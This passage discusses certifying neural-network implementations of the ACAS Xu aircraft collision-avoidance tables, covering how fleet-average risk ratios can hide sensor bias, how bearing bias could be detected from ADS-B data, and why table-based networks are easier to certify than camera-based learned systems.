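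An average risk ratio can also hide a sensor bias that affects only a few aircraft. For example, if 1 aircraft in 50 had a bias that raised its risk ratio from 0.10 to 0.60, the fleet average would be only 0.11, which might be accepted. Yet the affected aircraft would have six times the risk of the others in every encounter until someone corrected the fault. The manufacturer would therefore need to report results for biased aircraft separately, or show that maintenance checks would find the bias.

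Operators could look for bias in an aircraft's bearing measurements by comparing them with ADS-B positions over many normal flights. If random bearing errors have a standard deviation of 10 degrees, the average of 100 independent readings has a standard deviation of 1 degree, so a constant bias of 5 degrees would be clear. Drifting errors would require more readings, and a bias that depends on the intruder's direction would require a separate average for each direction.

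### Would approval help other learned systems?

There is a strong case that a network trained to reproduce a table is the easiest learned system to certify. The table contains the answer the network should reproduce for every state on its grid, so engineers can train on the whole table and then check every entry instead of estimating performance from a sample. Christensen and colleagues argue that this replaces a statistical limit on errors with an exact result, and that the choice of network affects only the size of the safety net, not whether the system can be certified.

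Most learned systems have no such reference. A camera image of 100 by 100 pixels in 256 shades of grey can take about 10²⁴⁰⁸² possible values, too many to check, and no table lists which of them contain an aircraft. Katz and colleagues regard the move from TCAS rules to ACAS X tables as a regulatory step towards more complex systems, but they expect approval of neural networks to depend also on the wider system around them.

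Systems without a table may have other routes to approval. Christensen and colleagues cite work on a runway sign classifier that fits existing assurance methods up to level C, but they consider standard methods insufficient at higher levels. They also cite a review which concluded that no single technique, whether formal proof, monitoring or a protective design, was enough for every level.

The table also weakens the case for using a network. A manufacturer that needs only the advisories could use the exact decision diagrams of Boniol and colleagues and avoid the certification problem. A network is more useful when no table exists or when the inputs are too complex to list. But then the manufacturer can't check the network against a table and has to rely on the error model, closed-loop evidence, simulation and monitoring, which are the weakest parts of the ACAS Xu argument.
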